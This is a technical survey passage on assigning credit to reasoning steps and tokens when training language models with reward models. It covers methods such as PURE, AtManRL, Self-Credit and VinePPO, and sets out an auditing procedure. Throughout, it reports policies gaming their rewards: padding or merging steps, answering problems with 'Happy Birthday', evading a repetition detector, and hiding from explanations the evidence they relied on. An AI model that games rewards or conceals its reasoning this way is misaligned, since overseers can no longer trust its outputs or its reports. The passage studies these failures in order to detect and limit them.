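Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran that experiment. The usual rule credits each reasoning step with its reward-to-go. With $r_i$ as the process reward model's score for step $i$ of $n$, the credit is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Their method, PURE, maximises the expected lowest step score instead. When researchers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, they typically rank each solution by its worst step, and PURE brings the same standard into training. If $w$ is the worst step, then

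$$G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In practice, PURE rescales the step scores and then adds them up as before:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step and the sum becomes the minimum. The main experiments used $T = 0.1$.

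The next table shows one response from training, with $T = 1$ and no baseline. The policy wrote three steps about how to approach the problem, then made a mistake in the second step of the solution.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
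| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum strongly rewards the thinking steps even though the solution fails, and it penalises every attempt to solve the problem. PURE penalises all nine steps, with the largest penalty on the first mistake.

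Policies trained on the sum learned to write out reasoning without solving the problem. One response to a trigonometry problem had seven headed steps explaining which identities to use and a closing recommendation to add up the results, but no calculations.

Cheng and colleagues trained the process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of solution steps, and the policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed credit collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Training still collapsed when a tenth of the problems also had an answer check. With PURE, training stayed stable for 200 updates. The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint from each run.

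| Policy | Untrained | Answer check only | PURE, reward model only | PURE, plus answer check on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over the answer check alone come from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems.

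The rule clearly contributed to the difference, since the reward model was the same. It is less clear that taking the minimum helped, because summed credit is also much larger and the collapse may partly come from oversized updates. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, PURE reached 42.8% with $T = 1$, 45.6% with $T = 0.1$ and 42.8% with $T = 0.01$. At $T = 1$ the rule is closer to a weighted average than a minimum (the worst step in the example above gets 24% of the weight), yet accuracy was still higher than the untrained model's 38.6%. Keeping total credit from growing with the number of steps may matter more than finding the worst step.

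Policies can also game rewards that average over steps. One reward in *ScalePRM* depends partly on the fraction of steps judged correct, and policies raised that fraction by adding trivial steps ("step inflation"). If three of five steps are correct, adding five trivial ones raises the fraction from 60% to 80%. Another rule divides each step's reward by the number of steps, and policies responded by putting the whole solution inside a single step tag, which earned 1/1.

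### Saying as little as possible

Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to pad, but it favours short responses, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the response in the table had stopped after the thinking steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70.

Every PURE run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed this way. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward rose while accuracy fell sharply at around update 270. The policy had started answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless sentence can't reflect that nothing follows. Scoring a response by its worst step also contributes, because one harmless sentence is then enough for full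 credit. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, which learned to promise a solution and then stop, was also trained on worst-step scores.

Answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiments, but training still collapsed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. The collapse came at update 365, soon after long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. Giving zero reward to detected repetition didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

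*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later found a similar problem using PURE's rule with two kinds of process reward model. With Qwen2.5-7B, policies exploited both before training finished. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that PURE "solves" the bias of summed credit, because PURE removes one way to exploit the scores and delays others.

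The clearest case of exploiting a rule involves the baseline. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.6. The one with two steps keeps 0.4, and the one with six keeps nothing. The policy learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps and wrote each solution as one very long step, gaining credit through formatting alone. Subtracting a baseline per token, scaled by the maximum response length, fixed the problem.

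PURE may have another loophole, though nobody has reported seeing it in training. Suppose the worst step so far scores 0.3 and one step remains. With $T$ near zero, a last step that scores 0.2 becomes the new worst step and gets a reward of 0.2, while one that scores 0.5 gets nothing. The worse step gets more credit because an earlier step's reward depends on a later choice, which is also why SCAR could favour the worse film review. The reversal occurs only when every step scores above zero, so it mostly affects solutions that the reward model rates as correct.

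### Text that attracts credit

When token weights come from a frozen reward model, the policy can still affect them by changing the text it generates. A token that receives a high weight can gain credit without improving the response, as the full stop did in the earlier example. For attention and gradient weights, this risk is only theoretical so far. The closest observed case is the CSCR ablation in which the policy ended up repeating "the" and "but".

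Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, show how far an attribution can move when only the input changes. They altered images so slightly that people could hardly see it, aiming for a chosen attribution map $h^t$ while keeping the network's output $g$ the same:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

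An attack slightly altered a picture of a dog so that it produced the attribution map of a cat. The attack worked on all six attribution methods tested, with 100 images for each. The network's predicted class never changed, and the median change in its output was about 0.001. The proposed explanation is curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that give the same output, so where that surface bends sharply, a small move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. Smoothing the network's activation functions when computing the attribution made the attack much harder.

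A policy is in a weaker position than this attacker. It can't change a word by 0.1%, and it learns from credit on sampled tokens rather than from thousands of gradient steps aimed at the attribution. But it doesn't need to produce an exact map. It would only need to find one word that reliably gets too much weight, and sampling can easily find common words.

Some designs limit how much credit such a word can receive. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the frozen reward model's gradient at each token with the direction in which GRPO would push the policy. The method preserves the sign and average of the response's advantage, so extra weight on one token has to come from other tokens in the same response and can't turn a penalty into a reward. The method can still favour one word over another when the two appear in different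 responses.

### When training changes the attribution

FlowTracer and OAR compute token weights from the policy itself, which creates a feedback loop. Each update changes what the policy writes and how it attends to that text, and both affect the next set of weights. A boosted word may become more common, and the policy may then attend to it more or less than before. No published experiment seems to have tracked this over a training run.

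Models can certainly have misleading attributions while predicting well. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers with a penalty for attending to chosen words:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\big(1 - \alpha^{\top} m\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ holds the attention weights and $m$ marks the chosen words, so the penalty grows as more attention goes to those words. In one task, each film review was paired with an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence, and attention to the review was penalised. BERT's highest attention to the review in any head fell from 96.2% to about 0.001%, while accuracy stayed above 90%. Accuracy was 50% without the review, so the penalised model was still using it.

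The workarounds differed between models and random seeds. Recurrent networks moved information to neighbouring words before the attention step. A simpler network that could not do this gave the penalised words longer vectors, which offset their small attention weights. Hiding the evidence sometimes reduced accuracy, as it did for the smaller networks on the film reviews.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did the same to gradients. They added a small second network to a BERT classifier and trained it to have large gradients on chosen tokens but make nearly uniform predictions. They computed the attributions with a formula close to P2T's. In sentiment analysis, the first word ranked highest in 8.3% of sentences before the change and 99.5% after it. Its average share of the credit rose from 6.2% to 67.8%, while 99% of predictions stayed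 the same. The change affected integrated gradients much less, raising the share of sentences in which the first word ranked highest from 2.2% to 2.8%. That share reached 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why a model can learn to game credit that is divided using gradients. A model's outputs on realistic inputs determine its gradient only in the directions in which those inputs vary, so training can change the gradient in other directions without changing those outputs. Text leaves especially large room for this, because real tokens are isolated points in the embedding space and a gradient measures how the output changes as the input moves away from them.

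In all three experiments, researchers deliberately optimised against the attribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies a different pressure. Suppose the reward $R_\theta(y)$ for a response $y$ depends on the policy's parameters $\theta$ through an attribution. The gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

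The first part of the gradient favours responses that already earn a high reward. The second changes the model's internals so that the same response would earn more. Pruthi and Wang and their colleagues used this second kind of gradient. PPO and GRPO leave it out because they treat credit as a fixed number. Sampling doesn't replace the second part, because a given text and set of parameters always produce the same attention pattern, so training never compares two patterns on the same text.

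Ordinary training is therefore much more likely to find words that attract credit than to change the model's attention patterns to gain credit. Those patterns can still drift as a side effect. Attention sinks, for example, are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output, and they can develop without anyone intending it.

### Rewarding the attribution directly

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) puts more pressure on an attribution than any method that only divides credit, because it rewards a response for having reasoning that its answer depends on. The method adds a mask to the policy's attention scores that suppresses the whole reasoning trace, then adjusts the mask for 200 gradient steps to make the answer likely again. Tokens whose attention must be restored count as influential. The method averages this influence over the reasoning and adds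 it as a reward to an outcome reward of 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The printed formula divides the final mask by its starting value of −0.4. This gives 1 to a token that stays suppressed and 0 to one that is fully restored. That is the opposite of the paper's stated aim, so the formula is probably missing a subtraction.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge questions (MMLU), and compared it with the same model trained on outcomes alone. Accuracy here is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

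| | GSM8K, outcome only | GSM8K, AtManRL | MMLU, outcome only | MMLU, AtManRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of reasoning | 186.6 | 104.4 | 240.0 | 129.5 |
| Stop words (%) | 28.8 | 21.6 | 38.5 | 37.5 |
| Numbers (%) | 11.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy (%) | 90.0 | 89.6 | 78.5 | 78.6 |

The policy clearly changed its text to suit the measure, but that doesn't make its reasoning more influential. The reward is an average, so deleting tokens with low scores raises it even if the remaining tokens matter no more than before. On GSM8K, numbers made up a larger share of the reasoning, but their count fell from about 21 to 18 per response. On MMLU, the text became 46% shorter but its mix of words barely changed, which looks more like general shortening than careful selection. Höth and colleagues did not compare AtManRL with a simple length penalty, which might have had much the same effect.

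Shorter reasoning with the same accuracy is hardly harmful. But the paper acknowledges that any gain in faithfulness is unverified, and that the reward may discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink". A policy that stopped correcting itself would look more efficient by this measure until it met problems that required self-correction.

### Credit that the model assigns in words

A model can also say which of its actions mattered. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that summarise their work when the context gets long and cite the turns they consider decisive. Each citation can raise the weight on that turn's GRPO advantage. Yin and colleagues worried that the policy might cite every turn, so they told it in the prompt to cite "usually 2 to 5 turns, NEVER every turn". The automatic check rejects an empty citation line and removes turn numbers that don't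 exist, but it doesn't enforce a maximum.

The main safeguard compares 16 attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same action if the documents they return overlap enough, and so do two visits to the same page. Uncited turns keep a weight of 1.

| Cited turn | Weight |
|---|---|
| In a successful attempt; at least two successes and no failures cite it | 2.5 |
| In a successful attempt; a failure also cites it | 1 |
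| In a successful attempt; any other case | 1.5 |
| In a failed attempt; at least two failures and no successes cite it | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| In a failed attempt; any other case | 1 |

Self-Credit outperformed every method it was compared with on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches. The lower rows show its results with one part removed or replaced at a time.

| Training method | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
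|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| Summaries with uniform credit | 36.9 | 32.1 |
| Best competing method | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| No comparison between attempts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| No penalty for repeated failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |

Yin and colleagues report no sign that the policy cited everything. A stronger model picked out the important turns, and the 8-billion-parameter policy's citations matched them with an F1 score of 69.3. Citing every turn would have scored 53.9. The incentive to cite every turn is also weakened because doing so would earn the citation no more credit, even though it would make the weights useless. The citation's tokens receive credit for the final outcome, with a fixed bonus if that outcome is successful, however many turns they name.

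They did see another kind of abuse. Without the penalty for repeated failures, the smaller policy searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer. They suspect that it was over-optimising the bonus, and the weights make this plausible. If half the attempts succeed, with advantages of +1 and −1, searches weighted 2.5 in successes and 1 in failures average +0.75, even if searching makes no difference to the outcome. The final answer automatically gets 1.5 in successes and 1 in failures, which averages +0.25, so training would reinforce searching more strongly than answering.

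The smaller model also did worse with unchecked citations (28.9%) than with summaries and uniform credit (32.1%). The test has only 83 questions, so the gap is about three questions and could be due to chance. The gap between the full method and unchecked citations is about ten questions, which is better evidence that the comparison between attempts matters.

Other methods also test what the model says about itself. *My FAULT* (2026) has an agent diagnose its errors, verifies the diagnoses and links the resulting credit to task outcomes. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the policy names the step where a failed solution went wrong, then writes several continuations from that point and learns from their rewards. The policy's claim earns no credit itself and only determines where the continuations start, so if the policy names a harmless step, those attempts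 are wasted.

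## How can misplaced credit be detected and limited?

An audit can detect misplaced credit by comparing token weights with effects that the experimenter has planted or measured. Several remedies reduce particular errors, though none corrects a reward model that scores the wrong things highly. Nobody seems to have published a full audit of this kind for a reward model, so the procedure below combines tests that researchers have used separately.

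### Plant a feature with a known effect

To begin the audit, the experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the reward model on pairs of responses in which the one containing a chosen marker is always labeled as better. Training continues until adding the marker to new responses raises their score by a known amount, say 0.5. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in classifiers similarly. The network itself has to learn the preference, because if a separate program added 0.5 to the finished score, the network's attention and gradients would stay the same and no attribution method could find the marker.

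The test works better with several markers, such as an unusual noun, a connective and a semicolon, each placed at the start, middle and end of responses. If each adds 0.5 to the score, a faithful method should raise each marker's credit by the same amount relative to the original reward model. If credit rises by 0.8 for the semicolon and 0.3 for the connective, the method has a systematic error. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted marker may be easier to find than a preference the reward model learned from human data.

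The audit also needs controls. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows why in a related problem. Nautiyal used GRPO to reinforce a habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", giving a bonus to some early responses that contained it, and then searched for those responses with gradient methods. The methods did more than four times better than chance, but so did ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, which used no information about the habit. This control matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. For P2T, a similar control would rank tokens by how far their embeddings are from the padding token's.

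Nautiyal's results also varied between repeats. Over five sets of generated responses, one method's score ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. An audit of a single reward model on a single set of responses could therefore be misleading.

### Resample the token and continue

Planted markers test score dependence. If the weights are meant to measure the advantage, the rest of the response has to be free to change. The experimenter cuts a response just before token $a_t$ and has the policy write $K$ continuations that begin with $a_t$, and $K$ more that begin with a freshly sampled token $a'_k$:

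$$\hat A_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(s_t, a_t, c_k) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(s_t, a'_k, c'_k)$$

Here $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are the continuations. A single token needs many of them. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used 256 continuations to estimate the chance of success at each point in a solution. The standard error is then at most 0.031, or 0.044 for the difference between two estimates. They also found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so even 256 continuations are too few to measure a typical step's advantage.

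Finding a pattern takes less computation, because the experimenter only needs averages over tokens of the same kind. With 8,000 continuations, the experimenter could test 1,000 commas with $K = 4$ or about 16 commas with $K = 256$. The sampling error in the average is about 0.011 in both cases, but the sample of 1,000 commas is much more representative.

Some weights, such as P2T's, measure the size of an effect and ignore its direction. A suitable reference for these weights is the "forking value", which *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines as the variance of the success probability over the policy's possible next tokens. The expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward, so their sum can be used to check the estimates. In the arithmetic example, the product contributes 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12, and the final number contributes 0.75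 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.12. The total of 0.24 equals the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability 0.6.

### Look for a pattern in the errors

After putting the weights and the reference on the same scale, the experimenter subtracts one from the other and regresses the error on surface features:

$$e_t = b_0 + b_1\,\text{position}_t + b_2 \log(\text{frequency}_t) + b_3\,\text{punctuation}_t + b_4\,\text{connective}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

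A coefficient that is reliably different from zero indicates a systematic error. Shares within a response add up to one, so their errors are not independent, and the coefficient's uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole responses. Adding the policy's uncertainty at each token as another variable can help explain a pattern. In He and colleagues' data, for example, connectives may have had large shifts mainly because they were hard to predict.

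The regression should use both the raw weights and the credit that enters the update, because PPO's reward-to-go removes most of any excess credit on the first token but not on the last token.

### Where the reference can go wrong

Deleting a token can change the score just because the text becomes unnatural. Resampling avoids this because the policy supplies every replacement. But where the policy is almost certain of a token, resampling nearly always returns the same token, so it can't measure how much the answer depends on that token. The oracle that Li, Kang and colleagues used has the opposite weakness, because it always substitutes the policy's second choice, however unlikely.

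Restarting in the middle of a response adds another kind of noise. While a model writes, the software stores its internal state for every token. Replay experiments usually discard that state and feed the text back in as a new prompt. This reproduces the state only approximately, because the hardware adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the response.

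Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured this noise on grade-school mathematics problems. He chose tokens where the model had a close second choice, and compared continuations after the original token with those after the alternative. He ran each comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored state and once after re-feeding the text. The table shows how often the credit estimate differed in sign (positive, zero or negative) from the first run, excluding tokens with zero credit in all three runs.

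| Model and continuations per option | Changed after re-feeding (%) | Changed in an exact repeat (%) | Full reversals after re-feeding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 33.8 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 35.7 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 36.8 | 23.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 (greedy) | 40.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, 4 | 35.4 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6 | 20.8 | 6.2 |
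| Qwen2.5-7B, 4, fixed order of addition | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of estimates that changed was therefore 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-feeding than with an exact repeat. This difference doesn't measure how wrong the credit was. Most changes were to or from zero. With four continuations per option, estimates move in steps of 0.25, so one different answer can turn zero credit into positive credit.

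The average shift in the main test was −0.011, with a confidence interval that included zero. Averages over many tokens, including the regression above, are therefore fairly reliable as long as the noise also averages zero within each kind of token. Selecting individual tokens is much less reliable. Matteson selected tokens whose estimates had an absolute value of at least 0.5, and measured overlap as the number of tokens selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either. The overlap with the first run was 0.34 to 0.90 after re-feeding and 0.63 to 0.96 in an exact repeat.

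Software that always adds numbers in the same order completely removed the noise in a test on 395 tokens. Where such software isn't available, Matteson recommends repeating the same run exactly to show how much the estimates vary when nothing has changed. His results cover one dataset and one version of one inference program.

*Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) explains that estimates from continuations are noisy early in a response and approach the final outcome later. An audit therefore needs more continuations for early tokens, or its estimates may be too imprecise to detect misplaced credit there.

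### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting attention by vector norms | Excess weight on sinks and punctuation | Mixing between positions in earlier layers |
| Keeping part of the credit uniform | Every attribution error, by the same factor | A smaller bias in the same direction |
| Capping the weights | Extreme errors on single tokens | Patterned errors below the cap |
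| Taking the sign from the verified outcome | Reward for confident tokens in wrong answers | Errors in how much credit each token gets |
| Estimating value by fresh continuations | Bias from attribution | Sampling noise and a high cost |

Multiplying attention by the norm of each token's vector would mainly help ABC. Contribution weights also include direction, but they measure a token's effect on a layer's whole output. A reward model's score depends on only part of that output, so a better correction would measure each vector along the direction that the scoring layer uses. No one seems to have published a training run that uses this correction. AttentionPO's simpler reset of the first token made little difference to its results, so a more accurate measurement might not improve the policy much.

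Adding a uniform component changes a weight $w$ to $(1-m) + m\,w$, which shrinks every error by the factor $m$. In the earlier example, the worse token had a weight of 2 and an expected score 0.2 above average, while the better one had a weight of 0.5 and an expected score 0.6 above average, and training favoured the worse token. With $m = 0.5$, the weights become 1.5 and 0.75, and training favours the better token, though little more than a third as strongly as it would with uniform credit.

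The same example shows how a cap works. When both options score above average, training favours the worse one only if

$$\frac{w_{\text{worse}}}{w_{\text{better}}} > \frac{c_{\text{better}}}{c_{\text{worse}}}$$

where $c$ is the expected score relative to the group's average. If no weight can be more than 1.5 times another, training can reverse a preference only between options whose expected scores are within a factor of 1.5. CSCR's limit of a 20% reduction works this way. A cap doesn't stop a word from gaining a little undeserved credit in every response, and over a long run that can still add up.

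CreditFilter combines several of these safeguards. It ranks the tokens in each response by the policy's uncertainty and reduces their weights exponentially down the ranking. The weights are never negative, and in correct responses they can't fall below a tenth of the top weight. When the policy's average uncertainty is high, the method moves back toward uniform credit, which it reached fully in 8% of training steps. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it beat DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by 7.7 points on MATH500 and by 10.5 and 9.1 points on two competition benchmarks, AIME24 and AIME25. The safeguards alone don't explain these gains, because the ranking and the shape of the weights also mattered. High uncertainty triggers the return to uniform credit, but it doesn't show whether the weights are wrong.

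### Letting the outcome set the sign

*EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that token-level methods mostly ignore whether a token helped or hurt. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, use the verified outcome to decide. Their token signal is how much more likely the trained policy is to write a token than the starting model was, standardised against tokens at a similar point in the other responses. With $\tilde s_{i,t}$ as that signal, $W_{i,t}$ as a weight that rises with the policy's uncertainty, and $\hat A_i$ as the GRPO advantage, the credit before a final normalisation is roughly

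$$\hat A_i + 0.2\,\Psi_{i,t}, \qquad \Psi_{i,t} \propto W_{i,t}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat A_i)\,\tilde s_{i,t}$$

When a response fails, the sign flips, so tokens the policy has become more confident about get a larger penalty. This "outcome anchoring" is meant to stop the policy from receiving credit for confident mistakes.

It doesn't guarantee that every token's credit has the same sign as the response's advantage, because $\tilde s_{i,t}$ can be negative. When seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of only +0.38. If $\Psi$ has a standard deviation of 1, a token two standard deviations below average gets 0.38 − 0.40 = −0.02, even though the answer was right. CSCR and CreditFilter avoid this by multiplying the advantage by a weight that is never negative.

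ERPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 8.8% to 9.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 12.2% to 14.1% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 19.4% to 20.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues' main experiments don't include a run without the anchoring, so its share of these gains is unknown. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* also gives some reason to doubt the token signal. It compared several token rewards with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, leaving out anything that reweighting whole responses could achieve. A reward from fresh continuations had a cosine of 0.84 with that direction. A log-ratio signal like ERPO's had a cosine of −0.01, the same as the continuation reward after shuffling.

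Yu and colleagues argue that ERPO prevents reward hacking because its credits sum to zero within each group of responses. But a fixed total doesn't prevent credit from going to the wrong tokens, as the examples with ABC and SCAR showed.

### Replacing attribution with fresh continuations

VinePPO does without attribution. It estimates the value of each point in a solution by sampling $K$ continuations and averaging their rewards, and credits each reasoning step with the change:

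$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(c_k), \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and $K$ defaults to 9. Every token in a step gets the same credit, so a comma can't get more than the words around it. Replay noise should do little harm here, since training averages over many estimates.

For most of training, PPO's value network, which VinePPO replaces, was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO's updates took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion one, but it still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3 times sooner, respectively.

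*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed by estimating values at fewer points. For long responses, it arranges the continuations as a tree and also trains on them. Its method for short responses reached 56.7% on GSM8K with the 1.1-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. Much of that gain didn't require continuations, since GRPO reached 53.6% when trained only on tokens to which the policy had assigned lower probability. On MATH500, the tree method beat GRPO by 11.6 points when responses could use 2,000 tokens of context, but by only 0.8 points at 32,000, so it may have taught the model to finish sooner more than to solve harder problems.

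The case for continuations is weaker when GRPO gets equal tokens or training time. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the continuation reward led GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points at equal tokens and 7.8 at equal training time. A version closer to VinePPO trailed by 1.1 points at equal training time.

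Guo and colleagues, however, beat GRPO at equal time on GSM8K. The results may disagree because of differences in how many new problems were available. Their GRPO run overfitted a fixed training set, and learning more from each problem helps more when additional samples of the same problems would add little. The matched-compute runs also adapted VinePPO instead of reproducing it. A team without enough compute to run continuations throughout training can still run them on a small sample of tokens to audit a method that uses less compute.

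### When the reward model itself is wrong

Suppose the reward model's score is $R = R^* + q$, where $R^*$ is the response's true quality and $q$ is a quirk, such as the extra 0.1 for "Certainly". The policy gradient then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[q]$$

Any unbiased method of assigning credit follows both parts of the reward. Estimating credit from fresh continuations, for example, would measure the 0.1 accurately, and training would then reinforce it. A method could avoid the second part only by being unfaithful to the reward model in exactly the right places, and nobody could design such a method without already knowing the quirk. Developers therefore have to change the scorer. They could retrain it on pairs where the better response lacks the quirk, check answers by other means, or give it information it lacked.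 Faithful attribution can help them find the quirk, because heavy credit on "Certainly" is a reason to test that word.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* gives a small example of fixing the scorer. The default answer checker also accepted answers outside the required box, and some policies gradually stopped using the box, under both GRPO and other training methods. Retraining with a checker that accepted only boxed answers eliminated the problem without lowering accuracy.

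A reward model receives only text, so it can't detect whether an explanation describes how the policy reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) uses attribution to supply this missing information. In one of the paper's two tests, the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about a profession. In the other, the prompt contained the solution to a mathematics problem and an instruction not to use it. Llama-3.1-8B used it anyway, and its responses rarely acknowledged this. Selecting the best of 16 responses with a reward model raised accuracy from 74.7% to 93.3% but lowered the rate of acknowledgement from 2.2% to 1.2%.

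To test whether an answer depended on the forbidden information, they removed that information from the prompt and had the policy answer again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the policy had used the information, and the reward model scored the amended response. Under a stricter rule, they added the sentence only if the original answer was correct (or stereotypical) and the new one was not.

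They then used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were misleading with the larger of two reward models, judged by the majority of 16 responses.

| Training | Mathematics | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.7 |
| DPO, ordinary scores | 39.0 | 26.0 |
| DPO, admission if the answer changed | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| DPO, stricter rule | 34.3 | 15.2 |

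The admissions undid most or all of the harm from DPO in the pronoun test, but less than half of it in mathematics. With a single greedy response per problem, the same reward model led to slightly more misleading explanations in mathematics with admissions than without. The method also requires someone to know in advance which part of the prompt to remove. It would miss a reward model's bias toward "Certainly", because the test changes the prompt and doesn't examine which words in the response contributed to the score.
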